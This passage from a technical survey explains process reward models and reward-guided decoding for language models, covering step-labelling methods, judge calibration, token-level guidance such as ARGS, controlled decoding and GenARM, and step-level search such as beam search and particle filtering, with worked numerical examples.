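A developer can also use a prompted model once, to label training data for a smaller judge. *PRO-Step* (2026) did this for a system that searches documents and reasons about what it finds. People who relabelled 50 of its solutions agreed with the 32-billion-parameter labelling model on 84% of steps. A second check compared the labelling model with a frontier model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for final answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the labeller had to decide whether a thought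 added anything useful. Reasoning steps were only a tenth of that sample, but they make up nearly all of a mathematical solution.

### StepWiser: a judge that reasons before its verdict

*StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combined rollout labels with a judge that writes out an analysis of each step. It first addressed how to divide a solution into steps. Most systems split at blank lines, which often separates a phrase such as "for the second term, we have" from the equation it introduces, leaving the judge little to assess in either piece.

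They taught the generator to mark its own divisions instead. A 70-billion-parameter model divided correct solutions into chunks, each with one purpose and continuous reasoning, and they then trained the generator on the divided solutions. The 1.5-billion-parameter version went from 9.6 steps per solution to 6.0, and the 7-billion-parameter version from 9.9 to 6.8, with no loss of accuracy. Labeling fewer steps also takes fewer rollouts.

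Next, the generator wrote 16 continuations from the end of every chunk. Xiong and colleagues compared three ways of turning the success rates into labels:

- **Any success.** A chunk is good if at least one continuation after it succeeds.
- **Ratio.** A chunk is good if the success rate after it, divided by the rate before it, exceeds a threshold.
- **Success plus progress.** A chunk is good if the success rate after it, plus a multiple of the change in the chance that best-of-4 would succeed, is positive.

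In the bakery problem, the generator's chance of success is about 43% before the first line and 5% after "3 × 12 = 32". The ratio is 0.12, well below the thresholds used (0.8 for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger), so the ratio rule labels the line bad. The any-success rule would more often than not label it good. The thresholds allow small declines, so a drop from 60% to 10% counts as bad but a drop from 60% to 55% still counts as good, even though Xiong and colleagues give that smaller drop as an example of what the any-success rule overlooks.

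Xiong and colleagues trained the judge with reinforcement learning. For each new chunk, the judge read the problem and the earlier chunks along with the new one, wrote an analysis, and ended with "Positive" or "Negative". It made four attempts per chunk and earned a reward of 1 for each verdict that matched the label. Training then made the rewarded attempts more likely. The any-success rule labeled 70% of the smaller model's chunks good, so a judge could do well by approving everything. To prevent this, they discarded examples until good and bad chunks were equally common.

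They then used the judge to guide the generator. Whenever the judge rejected a chunk, the program deleted it and the generator wrote another, up to five times. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter models, with an ordinary classifier trained on the same labels for comparison. Accuracy is the average over two sets of mathematics problems. The generator alone reached 57.4%.

| Labelling rule | ProcessBench, classifier | ProcessBench, StepWiser | Accuracy guided by classifier | Accuracy guided by StepWiser |
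|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any success | 38.9 | 53.8 | 59.6% | 61.9% |
| Ratio | 35.7 | 60.5 | 61.3% | 63.3% |
| Success plus progress | 39.7 | 61.9 | 61.5% | 63.2% |

The written analysis and the reinforcement learning each account for about half of the improvement on ProcessBench. With the ratio rule, a judge trained by reinforcement learning to give its verdict without first writing an analysis scored 47.9. Leaving the training data unbalanced also cut the score to 47.9, because the judge approved too much. The analysis added only 2 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, so a small model seems to have little reasoning ability to apply.

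Improving error detection by more than 20 points led to a gain of only about 2 points when the judge guided the generator. Even a classifier that misses many errors catches enough of them to help, and five attempts per chunk won't be enough if the generator can't solve the problem.

The method takes considerable computation. Labelling took 14 days on eight A100 processors for the larger model, and training the judge took about 5 more. With the ratio rule, the 7-billion-parameter generator discarded 295 tokens for every 653 it kept, and the smaller one discarded more than it kept. These counts exclude the judge's analyses. Xiong and colleagues did not compare the method with best-of-n, so the results don't show which of the two makes better use of computation.

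The judge also helped choose training data. For each problem, a program picked the correct solution with the highest average chunk score, and the 7-billion-parameter generator trained on those picks. Its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 63.0%, compared with 60.9% when the program selected by the final answer alone.

### Looking ahead and allowing for repairs

Some steps look wrong until you read what follows. For example, a generator may try an approach, find that it fails and use the failure to find a better one. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge that reads the rest of the solution before it assesses a step. The judge is also given its verdicts on earlier steps, and it checks whether the step is valid on its own, consistent with earlier steps, useful to later ones and relevant to the question.

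Giving the judge later text is easy when the solution already exists. While the solution is still being written, the generator must first write a continuation of every candidate step for the judge to read. With a 7-billion-parameter generator, a 4-billion-parameter judge and eight candidates per step, this raised the tokens per problem by 72% and the time by 42%. Average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems rose from 48.6% to 55.0%. The comparison used the same trained judge with and without the later text, so some of the gap may come from withholding an input the judge was trained with.

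Because the program has eight finished answers at every step, it also does much of what best-of-n does. The same judge reached 50.0% by choosing among eight complete answers, using about 163,000 tokens per problem instead of 262,000. Most of the search's advantage came from one set of competition problems.

After further training, the 4-billion-parameter judge scored 74.3 on ProcessBench, level with an earlier 7-billion-parameter judge that also reasons before giving a verdict. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 with only a prompt. A strong reasoning model may therefore be the most accurate judge available, but it would have to write a long analysis of every candidate step.

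Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, deal with repairs without looking ahead. Their judge treats the solution so far as either valid or containing an unresolved error. For each step it predicts two probabilities: b, that the step breaks a valid solution, and r, that it repairs a broken one. If v is the probability that the solution was valid before the step, then

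new v = v · (1 − b) + (1 − v) · r

Suppose the generator writes "3 × 12 = 32", with b = 0.9. The probability of a valid solution falls from 1 to 0.10. The next line, "32 − 20 = 12", has b = 0.05 and r = 0.02, which leaves it at 0.11. Then the generator writes "Wait, 3 × 12 is 36, so 16 rolls are left", with b = 0.02 and r = 0.9, and the probability rises to 0.91. (The values of b and r are invented.)

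Because each probability depends on the one before, a label for the final answer also trains the judge's predictions for the earlier steps. Gan and colleagues could therefore combine a fifth of Lightman and colleagues' human-labelled data with cheap labels on final answers, in a ratio of one to three. They tested a 4-billion-parameter judge in a beam search with a 1.7-billion-parameter generator:

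| Training labels | Beam search accuracy | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Human step labels only | 59.7% | 58.3 |
| Final-answer labels only | 69.5% | 56.2 |
| Both | 72.2% | 65.8 |

Judges trained on final-answer labels were better at guiding the model, while those trained on human step labels were slightly better at finding errors. The theory predicts this, since steering depends on future success, but the larger number of final-answer labels may also have helped. When Gan and colleagues set the repair probability to zero, beam search accuracy fell from 72.2% to 68.9%.

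### Checks before use

A judge that chooses well among finished answers may be of little use on unfinished ones. Zhang and colleagues found that existing PRMs often gave their lowest score to the final-answer step. Such a judge mostly scores the answer itself, which is too late to guide the steps that led to it. You can check for this by plotting where a judge's lowest scores fall, which takes a few minutes and needs no new labels.

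The test examples should come from the generator that the judge will guide. On RewardBench, a popular test that pairs answers from different generators, an 8-billion-parameter judge came within 4 points of the 70-billion-parameter version. When Zhou and colleagues had the two judges rank answers from a single generator, the larger one was over four times as helpful (0.177 versus 0.039). Answers from different generators differ in style, which a weak judge can use to rank them, but candidate steps from one generator look much alike.

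ProcessBench tests how accurately a judge finds the first wrong step, and its separate scores for sound and flawed solutions are more informative than their average. The judge that Zhang and colleagues trained on a prompted model's labels passed 95% of sound olympiad-level solutions but found the first error in only 22% of flawed ones. Missing errors is the worse fault for steering, because a false alarm usually only means redrawing a step.

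A judge can also score poorly on a benchmark because the two define errors differently. *LeanPRM* (2026) labels steps by translating them into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and marks the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. Over one training run, the number of solutions in which the LeanPRM judge flagged an error too early by ProcessBench's standard grew from 158 to 379. The developers suspect that this difference in standards explains most of the judge's shortfall on the benchmark, but they have not tested this. Reading a few dozen of the disagreements would help settle the question.

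A judge is calibrated if, among prefixes it scores at 0.7, the generator goes on to succeed 70% of the time. Beam search uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't need a calibrated judge, but the exact sampling rule does. In the bakery problem, the true values of 0.80 and 0.05 give the correct first line a 94% probability under that rule. An overconfident judge that scores the two lines at 0.90 and 0.45 still ranks them correctly, but it lowers that probability to 67%.

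Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, measured calibration with rollouts. They grouped prefixes by score and averaged the gap between the mean score and the actual success rate in each group. For a widely used 7-billion-parameter PRM, the gap was 28 points when a 1-billion-parameter generator worked on competition problems of mixed difficulty. It reached 51 points for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the much harder AIME problems. The errors were mostly overestimates. One reason is that the judge's input doesn't identify the generator that will continue the text, and a weak model may fail on a prefix that a strong model would finish easily.

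Park and colleagues also showed that overconfidence can reduce accuracy. They used the judge's estimate to set how many answers best-of-n drew, up to 64. With the original scores, it drew about one answer per question, and the 1-billion-parameter generator solved 23% of the problems, compared with 48% when it always drew 64. They then collected rollouts on 500 training questions, retrained the judge's output layer to predict a range for the success rate, and used the cautious end of that range to set the number of answers. The generator solved 46% with about two thirds of the samples, and the calibration gaps of 28 and 51 points shrank to 9 and 7.

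A small gap is not enough by itself, because a judge that gave every prefix the generator's average success rate would have no gap but could not distinguish good steps from bad ones.

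## Adjusting the probability of each token

The most fine-grained way to use a judge is to change the probability of every token just before the generator draws it. In practice, a program follows an approximate version of the exact sampling rule:

1. The generator computes its probabilities for the next token, and the program keeps the most likely few, often ten.
2. The judge scores the text so far with each candidate token attached.
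3. The program multiplies each candidate's probability by a number that rises with its score, then rescales the results to sum to one.
4. The program draws a token from the new probabilities, appends it and starts again.

Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the judge estimates the chance of a good answer after each at 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. The products are 0.12, 0.24 and 0.09, which add up to 0.45. Dividing by that sum gives new probabilities of 0.27, 0.53 and 0.20. The second token is now the most likely, and the first falls to second place. The third has the highest score from the judge but is still the least likely, because its original probability was only 0.1.

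### Guidance strength

If the program squares the judge's scores before multiplying, the probabilities become 0.08, 0.65 and 0.27. The exponent is the guidance strength in this example. The last column of the table assumes that the judge is right and that the generator writes the rest of the answer without guidance.

| Exponent | First token | Second token | Third token | Chance of a good answer |
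|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no guidance) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 45% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 66% |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 78% |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 85% |
| Always take the highest score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 90% |

Each increase yields a smaller gain than the one before and moves the generator further from its usual distribution. The last row is 5 points higher than the row above it, but the KL divergence at this token more than doubles, from 1.08 to 2.30.

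An exponent of 1 is the exact rule when answers are either right or wrong and the judge's scores are the true values. A higher exponent can help if the judge's scores are too close together. For the overconfident judge in the bakery problem, squaring the scores raises the correct line's probability from 67% to 80%, closer to the 94% that the true values would give.

A reward model's scores are not probabilities and can be negative, so programs usually multiply each token's probability by e^(w · score) instead, where w is the guidance strength. One extra point makes a token 4.5 times as likely relative to the others when w = 1.5, but only 1.5 times as likely when w = 0.4. The right value of w depends on the scale of the judge's scores and on the generator, so it has to be set separately for each pair of models. *LLMdoctor* (2026) used w = 1.5 for one guidance method in its main tests, but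 had to cut it to 0.4 to avoid incoherent text when a small judge guided a larger generator.

### ARGS: borrowing a judge of complete replies

That method was *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024), which now serves mainly as a baseline. It applied an ordinary chatbot reward model to every prefix. The generator, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, wrote replies of up to 128 tokens to prompts from HH-RLHF, a set of conversations in which people marked the more helpful and harmless of two replies. At each position the judge scored ten candidate tokens, and in the main version the program chose the one with the best combined score instead of drawing one at random.

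ARGS raised the average reward by 19.6% compared with always choosing the most likely token. The same reward model guided the text and scored it, so this increase is weak evidence of better quality. GPT-4 compared the two methods' replies to 300 prompts and rated those from ARGS at least as good 64% of the time. Against random sampling from the 40 most likely tokens, the share was 54%, which doesn't establish an advantage because ties count in favour of ARGS.

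The examples clearly show that guidance can reduce repetition. When a user wanted a musical Christmas light display, the unguided model produced three questions about how many strings of lights to connect, while the guided one produced suggestions about types of lights, power strips, timers and a test run.

Raising w, the weight on the reward, increased the average reward only up to a point, after which the reward fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high w favours tokens that raise the reward immediately but make the whole reply worse. The reply also became less closely related to the prompt. Scoring 40 candidates worked about as well as scoring ten. With a 2.7-billion-parameter generator and ten candidates, a reply took 1.9 times as long as without guidance.

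Later tests with longer replies exposed the weakness of borrowing a judge trained only on complete ones, as the text often degenerated into gibberish.

### Controlled decoding: predicting the average reward

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes an older method that trained its judge on unfinished text from the start. The judge estimates V, the average reward of the finished reply if the unguided generator continues from the prefix. The program multiplies each token's probability by e^(w · V).

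For graded rewards, controlled decoding differs from the exact rule. It averages the reward over the continuations and then applies the exponential, whereas the exact rule averages e^(r/β). Suppose one token always leads to a reward of 0.5, while another leads to 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Controlled decoding gives both tokens the same value. Under the exact rule with β = 0.1, the second token's value is 74 times as high, because the tilted distribution strongly favours the half of its continuations that earn a reward of 1.

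Controlled decoding solves a narrower problem exactly. It finds the best probabilities for the next token, with a penalty for departing from the generator's own probabilities, assuming that the generator will write the rest unguided. This requires estimating an average reward, which is much easier than estimating an average of exponentials.

Mudgal and colleagues trained the judge in two ways. The first, like *FUDGE*, labels every prefix with the reward of the finished reply it came from. The second, CD-Q, can use existing replies that the generator didn't write. It moves each prefix's score towards the average of the judge's own scores for the prefixes one token longer, weighted by the generator's probabilities. CD-Q uses the real reward only at the last token, but with repeated training that reward also affects the scores of earlier prefixes.

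They also used the judge to score blocks of text. The generator writes K continuations of M tokens each, and the program keeps the one with the highest score and repeats the process. With PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, as both the generator and the starting point for the judge, this method reached the same reward as best-of-n with as few as a tenth of the candidates.

The cap on KL divergence helps explain the saving. The best-of-n formula gives a cap for each block, and these caps add up. Choosing among four candidates in each of four blocks gives a total of 4 × 0.64 ≈ 2.5, about the same as best-of-34, although the generator writes the equivalent of only four replies. The shift also accumulates in long texts. With twenty blocks the cap reaches 12.7, and Mudgal and colleagues kept their comparisons below a KL divergence of 10 because larger shifts showed clear signs of overfitting to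 the reward. Working in blocks also lets a chatbot display the first block while it writes the second, whereas best-of-n can't display anything until every reply is finished.

### Scoring the whole vocabulary at once

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *GenARM*, avoided a separate run for each candidate by using a judge that scores every possible next token at once. The score of a token is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives it, so the program only has to combine two sets of probabilities:

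new probability ∝ generator's probability × (judge's probability)^(1/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and 1/β is the guidance strength. Training needs only the usual comparisons of complete replies, but the judge learns a score for each token because a reply's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. In advice about people who disagree with you, a judge trained for harmlessness gave high scores to "respect" and "kind" and low ones to "ignore" and "cruel".

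Xu and colleagues repeated the ARGS test with 300 prompts and 7-billion-parameter models. GPT-4 preferred GenARM's reply in 65% of cases and ARGS's reply in 26%. Against direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the generator itself on the same comparisons, GenARM did about equally well, with 48% wins and 45% losses.

When the same approach used a 7-billion-parameter judge to guide a 70-billion-parameter generator, it recovered more than 70% of the improvement that DPO brought to the generator, measured by win rates on 805 prompts. It also beat best-of-16 at all three generator sizes tested, although best-of-16 generated sixteen replies for each one from GenARM.

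In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) kept the one-run design but changed what the judge predicts. Their judge, FaRMA, learns to rank complete replies and to give each prefix the same score as its highest-scoring one-token extension. When the scores match in this way at every step to the end of the text, a prefix's score is the highest reward reachable from it.

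They defend this choice with an example. One prefix leads to rewards of 6 and −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. Controlled decoding scores them 0 and 4, so it prefers the prefix that can't reach the best reply. This is a fair objection if the judge can steer later tokens away from the −6. But with weak guidance, the generator will often get the −6 anyway, and the average predicts the reward better. A true maximum would also overrate prefixes, because almost any prefix has some continuation that leads to a good reply, however unlikely the generator is to write it.

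The tests were small. On 100 Reddit posts, with a 1-billion-parameter generator and judge, a separate reward model scored the summaries:

| Method | Average reward | Standard error | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.98 | 0.18 | 2 minutes |
| Controlled decoding | 1.15 | 0.16 | 29 minutes |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 0.16 | 32 minutes |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 0.15 | 5 minutes |
| DPO (trained generator) | 2.08 | 0.18 | 2 minutes |

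Chance does not readily explain FaRMA's lead over ARGS, but controlled decoding is hard to distinguish from no guidance. In a dialogue test with a 2.8-billion-parameter generator and only 50 prompts, FaRMA scored 1.80 and ARGS 1.41, each with a standard error of 0.18. Using a judge half the size of the generator also gave a score of 1.41, and took 3 minutes instead of 5.

Much of the difference in time comes from how many times each method runs its models. For each summary, FaRMA ran the generator and judge a total of about 107 times, and ARGS ran them 657 times. But the number of runs is a poor guide to the waiting time, because a processor can score several candidates in parallel. When Xu and colleagues timed 128 tokens on one graphics card, ARGS took 7.7 seconds and GenARM took 7.3. Mudgal and colleagues describe controlled decoding with one run per token rather than ten, so the 29 minutes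 in the table partly reflect how Rashid and colleagues implemented it.

### Changing the goal while the model is in use

Since none of these methods changes the generator's weights, a developer can replace the judge without retraining the generator. A developer can also combine several judges and adjust the importance of each. Xu and colleagues trained one judge for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then multiplied the generator's probabilities by both judges' probabilities, each raised to its own exponent. When asked how to post a tweet that appeared to come from the president, a model trained only for helpfulness explained how, and one trained only for harmlessness refused. The guided model, with both judges given equal importance, advised against impersonation and suggested a parody account.

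With separate judges, each goal adds another model to run at every token. *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a single judge that takes the desired weight of each goal as an input. All goals share the same features inside the network, and the goal weights determine how much the network scales and shifts those features. On a safety task, this improved the available trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness by 18.5% in hypervolume, a standard score for a whole set of trade-offs. The improvement was 9.1% when a small judge guided a larger generator.

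Someone still has to choose the weights. Chittepu and colleagues' method, Lagrangian reward augmentation, derives them from a limit on the average safety cost. Its score for a reply is

score = reward − λ · cost

where a separate model estimates the cost, and a lower cost, which may be negative, means a safer reply. If one reply has reward 2 and cost 1, and another has reward 1.5 and cost −1, the first wins when λ = 0 and the second wins when λ exceeds 0.25.

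To find λ, they had the unguided generator write 20 replies to each of 2,000 prompts and scored them all. Reweighting these replies gives an estimate of the average cost under the tilted distribution for any λ, without generating new text. The average cost falls as λ rises, so a binary search quickly finds the value that just meets the limit. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the results were:

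| Limit on average cost | λ |
|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 |
| −5.00 | No value is enough |

The unguided generator rarely writes replies safer than the strictest of these limits, so tightening the limit slightly near that point makes the score depend almost entirely on safety. The limit applies to the average across replies, so an individual reply can still be harmful.

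The theory covers the tilted distribution over complete replies. For token-level guidance, λ is only a reasonable guess, because the judge only approximates the value of a prefix. In a test on 1,024 prompts, a reward model rated replies from three token-level methods, including ARGS and CD-Q, as less helpful than the unguided generator's. Chittepu and colleagues attribute the differences among the three to how well each judge scores prefixes, but guidance strength may also have contributed, since they used w = 2 for all three. Increasing λ also widens the gaps between scores, which strengthens the guidance unless w is reduced.

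It is less certain how much the choice of λ matters to users. With best-of-20, GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed as λ varied. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models used in the evaluation, so GPT-4o-mini may not have separated the two qualities well enough to detect the trade-off.

### Access and matching vocabularies

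Token-level guidance needs the generator's probabilities at every position. Many commercial services return only text or the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, so the method mainly suits people who run the generator themselves.

A judge that scores the whole vocabulary must also divide text into the same tokens as the generator. If the judge treats "unhappy" as one token and the generator writes "un" and then "happy", the judge's score for "unhappy" has no obvious counterpart among the generator's tokens. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) handled this in *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* by turning the judge's most likely tokens back into text, splitting that text with the generator's tokenizer, and carrying the probabilities over to the resulting tokens.

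A 1.5-billion-parameter judge guided models of 7 and 13 billion parameters that answer questions about images. The judge took 0.4 hours to train, on preferences that needed no human labels. To create these preferences, the generator described several altered copies of an image and merged the descriptions, and the merged version was treated as better than a description of the original alone. The paper reports gains of 8.6% on a test of general ability and 6.7% on a test of whether the model mentions objects that aren't in the image.

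Even with full access and matching tokens, the judge has to score very short fragments. When a reply so far contains only "The", the judge has little to base a score on. Many later tokens are largely determined by the text before them, such as the rest of a half-written name, so running the judge there gains little.

### Intervening at only a few positions

In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) therefore intervene only where the generator is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The three-token example has an entropy of 0.90 (using natural logarithms), which is below their threshold of 1.5, so the program would not intervene there. The threshold corresponds to a choice among about 4.5 equally likely tokens.

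The generator writes a segment, always taking its most likely token, until the entropy passes the threshold. The program then computes a gradient backwards through the judge to estimate how the reward would change if a different token started the segment. One gradient covers the whole vocabulary, so the candidates don't need separate runs. The program inserts the most promising token, and the generator rewrites the segment from there. After up to eight versions, the program keeps the one with the highest reward and moves on. Unlike reweighting, this method can insert a token that the generator would hardly ever choose.

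Lin and Zhang compared the method with ARGS and best-of-64, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama generator and a judge of the same size. In a safety test with a threshold of 1.5, inserted tokens made up 9.7% of the text. Lin and Zhang raised the threshold to 2.0 for MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The times are for 100 answers.

| Method | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro time | Helpfulness (out of 10) | Unsafe replies to harmful requests |
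|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 44.1% | Not reported | 8.03 | 54.0% |
| ARGS | 51.4% | 1,455 minutes | 8.12 | 43.1% |
| Best-of-64 | 52.5% | 1,293 minutes | 8.67 | 34.3% |
| Gradient-guided | 54.0% | 367 minutes | 8.75 | 26.2% |

The gradient-guided method beat best-of-64 on MMLU-Pro by about three of the 210 questions, so the time it saved is the more convincing result. That saving depends on long answers, and for short chatbot replies the method was slower, taking 252 minutes against 201 for best-of-64. Its safety gain came with more refusals of harmless requests than best-of-64 (3.6% against 0.4%), though fewer than the unguided model (6.0%).

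With a 3-billion-parameter generator and a weaker judge, the gradient-guided method lost most of its advantage over best-of-64, scoring 44.6% on MMLU-Pro compared with 44.2%. ARGS scored 37.3%, below the 39.5% that the generator reached alone.

Lin and Zhang also removed the gradient from the 8-billion-parameter system, so that the generator sampled alternative segments normally and the judge picked among them. Unsafe replies rose from 26% to 38%, but accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell only from 54.0% to 52.9%. The judge's choice among segments therefore accounted for nearly all the improvement over the unguided generator on reasoning questions.

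## Choosing among candidate steps

Most systems for mathematics and code call the judge once per step instead of once per token. A finished line gives the judge a complete claim to assess, and a solution of several hundred tokens needs only ten or twenty judgements. The judge also doesn't intervene while the generator is writing a step, so it can't cause odd spellings halfway through a word.

### Where a step ends

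A step usually ends at a blank line in mathematics and at a line break in code. Both are easy to detect, but they depend on how the generator formats its output. The main alternative is to end each step after a fixed number of tokens. Golowich and colleagues used blocks of 64 tokens for one set of competition problems and 128 for a harder set, because calls to the judge took most of the computation. They cut each block back to its last full stop, line break or similar mark, because the judge's scores were often unreliable for text that stopped in the middle of a sentence or formula.

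Blocks of equal length also finish at about the same time. When steps vary in length, the program can't compare the candidates until the longest one is finished. Jeong, Jeon and colleagues (2026) measured this wait in *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving*, using a 3-billion-parameter generator and a 7-billion-parameter judge. It typically took 20 to 55% of the running time, and more on harder problems.

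Judging at every blank line may also be too frequent. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, found that more than half of the changes in a judge's score over two steps were smaller than 1% of its range. They therefore varied g, the number of steps between judgements. Their program extends each surviving prefix by g − 1 unchecked steps, then writes several versions of the next step for the judge to score. With four surviving prefixes, four versions of each and twelve-step solutions, the generator writes 192 steps at g = 1 and the judge scores them all. At g = 3, the generator writes 96 steps and the judge scores 64.

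The best interval between checks, g, depended on the generator. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge reached about 88% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, with g = 3. With g = 1, it needed about four times the computation to reach 87.5%. A general-purpose 3-billion-parameter model did best when the judge checked every step. When computation was scarce, frequent checks were the safer choice for every model.

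### The best of several next steps

The simplest procedure keeps one prefix and chooses its next step from a small batch:

1. The generator writes n versions of the next step, typically 8 or 16. Its temperature, which sets how random the draws are, is around 0.7, since a low temperature would produce near-copies.
2. The judge scores each version together with the prefix.
3. The program appends the highest-scoring version and deletes the others.
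4. The program repeats this until the answer ends.

Liao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning*, tested this on MATH500 with a generator and judge of 1.5 billion parameters each. The generator alone solved 73.8% of the problems. Choosing among eight versions of each step raised this to 75.8%, and choosing among sixteen to 76.0%.

A softer variant draws a candidate step at random, with probability proportional to e^(w · score), where w is the guidance strength. With w = 20, a step that scores 0.1 higher than another is about seven times as likely to be drawn. Either way, the program keeps only one prefix, so it has no other to switch to if it picks a bad step.

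### Beam search

Beam search keeps several prefixes. It has two main settings, the number of candidates N and the number of continuations M from each survivor:

1. The generator writes N versions of the first step.
2. The judge scores every prefix.
3. The program keeps the N/M highest-scoring prefixes and deletes the rest.
4. The generator writes M next steps from each survivor, which brings the number of candidates back to N.
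5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the solutions end, then returns the highest-scoring one or takes a vote.

*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) gives a typical configuration: four candidate next steps per prefix, a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 20 steps. With eight candidates and a 7-billion-parameter judge, Jeong and colleagues raised a 3-billion-parameter generator's score on MATH500 from 60.6% to 76.2%, compared with 80.3% for a 32-billion-parameter generator without a judge. In Liao and colleagues' test with the smaller models, beam search solved 78.2% of problems with a beam size of four, and increasing the beam size to eight brought no improvement.

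If the judge scores steps separately, the program has to combine those scores into one for the whole partial answer. It can multiply them, take the lowest, or use only the latest. Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *Rollout Roulette*, also tried having the judge score the partial answer all at once, which worked surprisingly well.

Beam search has the weakness that it cannot recover a prefix once it has deleted it. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves how serious this can be for a version that ranks prefixes by the generator's own estimated probabilities and uses a reward model only at the end. Suppose the generator gives the right token a probability of 1/100 at every position. A hundred draws will produce it once on average, but in a case constructed in the paper, even 625 draws per prefix lose the right answer at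 least half the time. Rare wrong tokens that happen to be drawn look more probable than they are and crowd out the right one. Ignoring tokens that are drawn too seldom reduces the number of draws needed, as long as the right answer is also the generator's most probable one.

### Accepting or rejecting one proposal

Stepwise rejection sampling follows the exact sampling rule with a single prefix:

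1. The generator writes one version of the next step.
2. The judge estimates V(new), the value of the prefix with that step added. It already has V(old), the value without it.
3. The program accepts the step with probability V(new) / (η · V(old)).
4. After a rejection, the generator writes another version from the same prefix.

The constant η should be at least the largest factor by which one step can raise the value. In the bakery problem, the value is 0.425 before the first line, 0.80 after "3 × 12 = 36" and 0.05 after "3 × 12 = 32", so η is 0.80/0.425, or 1.88. The program always accepts 36 and accepts 32 one time in sixteen. It takes 1.88 proposals on average to accept a line, and that line is 36 with probability 94%, as the exact rule requires. A larger η gives the same probabilities but more rejections. With a smaller η, the best steps would need acceptance probabilities above 1, so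 they would be chosen too rarely.

Practical systems usually either limit the number of attempts, as Fadeeva and colleagues do with their five candidates, or replace the random decision with a fixed threshold.

### Particle filtering

Particle filtering also extends N prefixes at once, but it chooses the survivors by lottery:

1. The generator writes the first step of N separate answers, called particles.
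2. The judge scores each prefix, and the program gives it the weight V(new) / V(old).
3. The program draws N times from the prefixes, with probabilities proportional to the weights. It can draw the same prefix more than once, and it deletes any prefix it never draws.
4. The generator continues each copy separately, and the program returns to step 2.
5. When the answers are complete, the program draws one by weight. For mathematics it usually returns the highest-scoring one instead.

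The program divides by the old value because the previous random draw already took it into account. Puri and colleagues instead draw in proportion to e^score, using the score of the partial answer so far, so a good early step can count again in every round. If the program stores the computation for shared prefixes, the generator uses about as much compute as it would to write N complete answers.

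The bakery problem shows how this differs from beam search. Three trays hold 12 rolls each, the bakery sells 20 rolls, and the rest go into bags of 4. Suppose the generator writes the four candidate first lines below and the judge misses two arithmetic errors. Only the third line is correct, and its approach is unusual. It calculates that the three trays would fill 9 bags and the 20 sold rolls would have filled 5, so 4 bags remain.

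| First line | Judge's score | Beam search keeping two | Chance of surviving particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 12 = 32 rolls | 0.9 | Kept | 91% |
| 3 × 12 − 20 = 14 rolls left | 0.6 | Kept | 76% |
| Each tray fills 12 ÷ 4 = 3 bags | 0.3 | Deleted | 48% |
| 20 − 12 = 8 rolls left | 0.2 | Deleted | 34% |

Beam search is certain to delete the third line, so every answer it can return starts with an error. Particle filtering has a 15% chance of picking that line on each draw, because the line's score is 0.3 out of a total of 2.0. The chance that all four draws miss it is 0.85⁴, or 52%.

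Suppose the lottery yields two copies of the first line and one each of the second and third. The generator continues them:

| Continuation | Score before | Score after | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 − 20 = 12 rolls left (two copies) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 each |
| 14 ÷ 4 = 3.5 bags | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Three trays fill 9 bags | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The correct solution now has a 49% chance of being picked in each draw and a 93% chance of surviving. Beam search would continue each wrong line twice, then most likely drop the half-bag and give 3 as its answer.

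But random selection can lose the right line even when the judge scores it highest. Beam search always keeps the line in that case, while the lottery in the first table loses it 9% of the time. Systematic resampling, which Golowich and colleagues used, mostly solves this. The program picks one random starting point and takes N evenly spaced draws from there, so a prefix due 1.8 copies on average gets either one or two. Applied to the first table, this method always keeps the top two lines, and it keeps the third 60% of the time and the fourth 40%.

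Puri and colleagues argue that random selection suits an imperfect judge. The judge often overrates the answer it scores highest, whereas sampling spreads the selection over many good-looking answers. On two sets of competition problems, they report that accuracy improved 4 to 16 times faster with added computation under random selection than under deterministic search.

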